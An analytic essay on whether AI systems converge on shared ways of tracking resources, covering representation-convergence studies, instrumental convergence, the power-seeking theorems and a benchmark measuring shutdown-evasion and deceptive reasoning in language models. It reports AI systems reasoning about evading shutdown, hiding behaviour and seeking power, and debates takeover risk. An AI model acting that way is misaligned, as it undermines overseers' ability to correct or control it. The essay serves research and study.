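One reason to expect AI systems to share ways of thinking is the natural abstraction idea, which holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to many kinds of system. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops a mathematical version. A truck's fuel level is an informal example. A driver who knows the level learns nothing more about today's range from yesterday's driving. A driver can also work out the level from more than one source, such as the gauge or the distance driven since the last fill.

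Systems that predict one part of the world from another, and can store only limited information, should tend to represent natural latents because these variables are the smallest summaries sufficient for the prediction. Natural latents can also be inferred from several different inputs, so systems that cannot rely on any single input should track them too. *Natural Latents* offers this reasoning as an intuition, since its main subject was not whether different systems converge on the same variables.

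There is reason to expect that many AI systems will represent how much of a resource is left. There is less reason to expect them to agree on what it is worth, because the value of an extra unit (its shadow price) depends on the system's goal. A baker who makes bread will value a bin of flour more than one who makes only meringues, which contain no flour, even if both know exactly how much is in the bin.

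### Are neural networks becoming more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, the researchers found each input's nearest neighbours in each network's activations and measured how many neighbours the two networks shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. When the researchers compared language models' activations for captions with vision models' activations for the matching images, the language models that predicted text better also resembled the vision models more closely.

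Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models come to share representations. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, training favours simple solutions, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The third reason fits the games with keys, where levels with surplus keys rule out the habit of grabbing every key. They limit their argument to systems trained to do many things, since a narrow system may do better with shortcuts. They also note that the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1.

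Later studies dispute how much of this convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise by chance in larger networks. Wider layers inflate the scores, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for a good match. The researchers measured the chance level by shuffling which caption went with which image. After they corrected for it, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of inputs, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. The models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

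Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the agreement on neighbours. With 1,024 images and captions to choose from, a vision model and a language model shared on average 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, the average fell to 0.08. A small collection may contain only one other car, so both models pick it. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a car of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

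Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace part of the dispute to the choice of test. Two models can place the same items near each other but at different distances, so they can pass a test that compares neighbours and fail a stronger one that compares distances. Enlarging the collection while keeping the number of neighbours fixed also makes the test compare finer detail, which explains at least some of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction for chance can itself remove a trend when it is applied to the best-matching pair of layers. Shi and colleagues therefore regard it as an open question whether the whole arrangement of items converges across models.

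Even strong convergence of this kind would only show that networks represent images and sentences similarly, not that they plan or use resources similarly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that the similarity is concentrated in the stages that process the input and does not extend to the computations that turn that input into a decision. The similarity was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

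Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied something closer to planning. They trained networks to predict the effects of actions in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope that a robot moves. Each network saw the environment through a different pretrained vision system. During training, the networks whose vision systems were transformers, the design behind most language models, generally grew more alike, while the one that used an older design, ResNet, stayed different. How similar the networks were also seemed partly independent of how well they supported planning. The networks learned from prediction rather than reward, so the results don't show whether agents trained with reward would converge in the same way.

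### Inheritance and independent discovery

Biologists distinguish between traits that species inherit from a common ancestor and traits that evolve separately. Two species of bat both have wings because their common ancestor had them, so they count as one case of flight evolving. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, since their last common ancestor could not fly.

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, use similar network designs and go through similar training. If ten of them ration a budget sensibly, they may all have learned to do so from the same human authors rather than each working it out independently.

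Shared mistakes give some idea of how closely related models are. Models may agree on a right answer because it is right, but that cannot explain why they pick the same wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one large set of models, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7 percent expected from random choice. Two related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so models' mistakes may become more alike as they improve.

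Models can share errors for reasons other than shared training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all missed the same six of 46 difficult science questions, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes.

A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra cases. If n measurements have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of

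n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent measurements. Ten models with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 independent cases. A hundred models would still count as fewer than 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, ten models would count as about 3.6.

The 0.8 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured this correlation for budgeting, and the rates of shared errors are a different quantity. The correlation should also include only similarity due to common origins. If models are similar because tracking scarcity is useful, that similarity is the effect the forecaster is looking for.

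RL agents trained from scratch are better evidence than language models for predicting which ways of thinking AI systems will share, because they haven't been trained on human text. Foraging agents learned to stay longer in a patch when the next one was farther away, without inheriting this behavior from birds or learning it from books about them. Animals are useful for the same reason, but related species may behave alike because they share an ancestor. Great tits and starlings, for example, are both songbirds and may have inherited their foraging habits from a common ancestor. Similar behavior in a bird and an RL agent is therefore stronger evidence than similar behavior in two birds or two language models.

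RL agents are not fully independent either. The 12 agents in that foraging experiment shared a network design, a training method and a simulated world, so they are closer to one independent case than to twelve. Their designers also took the task from animal research. Huh and colleagues raise the broader concern that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could make the systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

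AI systems can also resemble each other because they share a network design. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612, so some of the resemblance between models exists before they learn anything.

### How far should a forecast move?

Bayes' rule shows why evidence from language models should change a forecast only a little. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to the convergence hypothesis, which is that learning to succeed is enough to make most capable agents track scarcity in a way that carries over to new conditions. The alternative is that the skill depends on human text or on training that targets it. All numbers in this example are invented.

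The forecaster first sees a language model ration a budget sensibly. This has a 90 percent chance of happening under the convergence hypothesis. It has an 80 percent chance under the alternative, because the model has read so much about budgeting. The rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two chances:

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.8) = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 to 1 are a probability of about 43 percent, so the forecast has risen by only three points.

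Suppose an RL agent that faces a ratio of keys to chests far outside its training range has a 60 percent chance of adjusting correctly if the convergence hypothesis is true and a 10 percent chance if the alternative is true.

| Observation, starting from 40 percent | Chance under convergence | Chance under the alternative | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rations its budget | 90% | 80% | 43% |
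| An RL agent adjusts to a new ratio | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| An RL agent fails to adjust | 40% | 90% | 23% |

The RL experiment moves the forecast a long way whichever result it gives, because the two hypotheses make such different predictions about it.

Counting related models as independent would produce false confidence. Ten successes by language models, each treated as separate evidence, would raise the forecast from 40 to 68 percent. If the ten count as only 1.2 cases, it stays at about 43 percent. (Raising the ratio to the power of 1.2 is a rough way to apply the formula, but it gives the right idea of the size of the effect.)

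### Tracking a resource and seeking more of it

Some of the best-known predictions about shared goals concern gathering resources, which, as the hoarded keys showed, is different from tracking them.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 were the most prominent early advocates of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for some of the same intermediate ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the main intermediate goals that they and others have proposed: survival, unchanged final goals, resources, information, better thinking and open options. Most of these can be seen as forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals.

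Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from his claim that many agents will pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first, because agents can care about several things at once. Thorstad, for example, could use more money but would not rob a bank to get it. He also argues that the main arguments for instrumental convergence do not establish a third, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

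### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the best-known formal argument. They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in that state, V(s) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from it, and E averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for being in the state. A state has high power if an agent in it could do well at many different goals.

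For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it can stay permanently, and only the reward in its final state matters. If the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the best reward is in the room in four of the six possible orders, so entering the room is optimal in most of them. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the room has a power of 2/3 and the shutdown state has a power of 1/2.

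The theorems generalise this pattern. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states. This requires a finite number of states, an agent that sees its full state and behaves optimally, and an environment with the right symmetries. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes later theorems that cover some non-optimal agents and some agents that learn their own goals.

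None of these conditions refers to fuel, money or keys. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Seeking more power is also not always optimal. In an example from Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) has only a one-third probability of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals.

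### Objections and replies

Thorstad makes three objections to inferring catastrophe from these theorems. The first is that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which matters most if an agent already has dangerous aims, and they do not show that agents will have such aims.

Second, the counting argument can easily be used to support the opposite conclusion. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, most ways of assigning rewards favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. This may seem absurd because a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. If so, the number of states is also a poor guide to what agents will do about shutdown.

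Third, an agent follows its own rewards, regardless of what most rearrangements of those rewards would favour. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, since designers try to specify good rewards and some reward functions are more likely than others. But they reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad also doubts that hoarding keys is a good model for advanced systems, because any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, a language model sometimes picked up a key even when there was no door to open.

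The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent, but does not count power among them. As Thorstad explains, Gallow finds that highly capable agents may prefer to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier work, defends a limited version of the claim. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. On this definition, agents with randomly chosen goals are more likely to choose the position that gives them more power, but many positions cannot be ranked this way.

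Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent. Neither position gives both agents more power, so a forecaster has to know something about their goals.

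The exception is near-total power, which almost any agent of this kind would find attractive unless getting it required great sacrifice or the alternative were already very good. Tarsney's argument therefore applies best to agents with a real chance of gaining such power, and much less to agents in a world where many others limit what they can do.

Evidence that agents track scarcity does not settle this debate, because how much an agent gathers also depends on its goal. A baker who needs ten loaves should stop buying flour at 20 kg, apart from a modest reserve. But if the baker wants as much money as possible, they should keep expanding as long as it is profitable, and tracking scarcity well would help them do so.

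### Measuring these tendencies in language models

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement. It tested 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training, on 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. Another language model judged whether each response contained reasoning typical of instrumental convergence, such as evading shutdown.

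| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| End of RL | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The RL stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. The rate of these tendencies ended below where it began, although it should have kept rising if rewarding success always strengthened them. In a preliminary test of a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

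The absolute rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of responses on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, some of their responses may have ended before the relevant part.

The benchmark covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deception. It does not cover gathering resources, which solving a maths problem rarely requires. The results are therefore evidence against a general rise in instrumental reasoning during this kind of training, but they do not measure resource-seeking.

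Training in a setting that rewards power may have a different effect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 study in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions.

A direct measurement would record how much an agent gathers beyond what its task and a sensible reserve require. One simple version counts how often a language model picks up a useless key. Another is the Sugarscape study, where some agents stopped moving once they had plenty of energy. A better test would give the agent a fixed order to fill and vary the cost of extra supplies. Researchers could then repeat the test, telling the agent to earn as much as possible, to separate the effect of the goal from a general tendency to accumulate.

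### Forecasts and what would count against them

The evidence supports some forecasts much better than others.

| Forecast | Support so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will adjust to scarcity if it varied during training and ignoring it cost them reward | Moderate: comparisons within the games with keys and shields | Well-trained agents that keep a costly fixed habit |
| Agents with different designs will represent the amount left of a hidden supply in compatible ways | Weak: theorems about memory, but no direct comparison | Equally successful agents whose representations of the supply cannot be translated into one another |
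| Other widely useful habits will appear across separately trained systems | Weak: general arguments and simulations | Predicted habits that appear no more often than randomly chosen ones |
| Capable agents will gather ever more resources whatever their goals | Very weak: a conjecture from theorems about options | Capable agents with limited goals that reliably stop when they have enough |

Researchers could test the second forecast by adapting a method from Li and colleagues, who connected parts of two trained networks through a small translating network and found that the combination could often still plan. With two RL agents that use fuel, researchers would transfer only the part that represents the fuel level, then check whether the second agent refuels when the first agent's tank is low.

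For the third forecast, researchers could ask forecasters to commit themselves before training begins. They would draw up a list of possible habits, including some that should not help, and the forecasters would give each a probability. Different teams would then train agents from scratch, using different algorithms, networks and games. For a forecast p, the penalty is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the habit appears and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent incurs a penalty of 0.04 if the habit appears and 0.64 if it does not, while always answering 50 percent incurs 0.25 every time.

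Forecasters who consider how useful a habit is should do better than those who know only how often habits on such lists tend to appear. The researchers should count each team's agents as one case if they share a design and a game, to avoid counting the same discovery several times.
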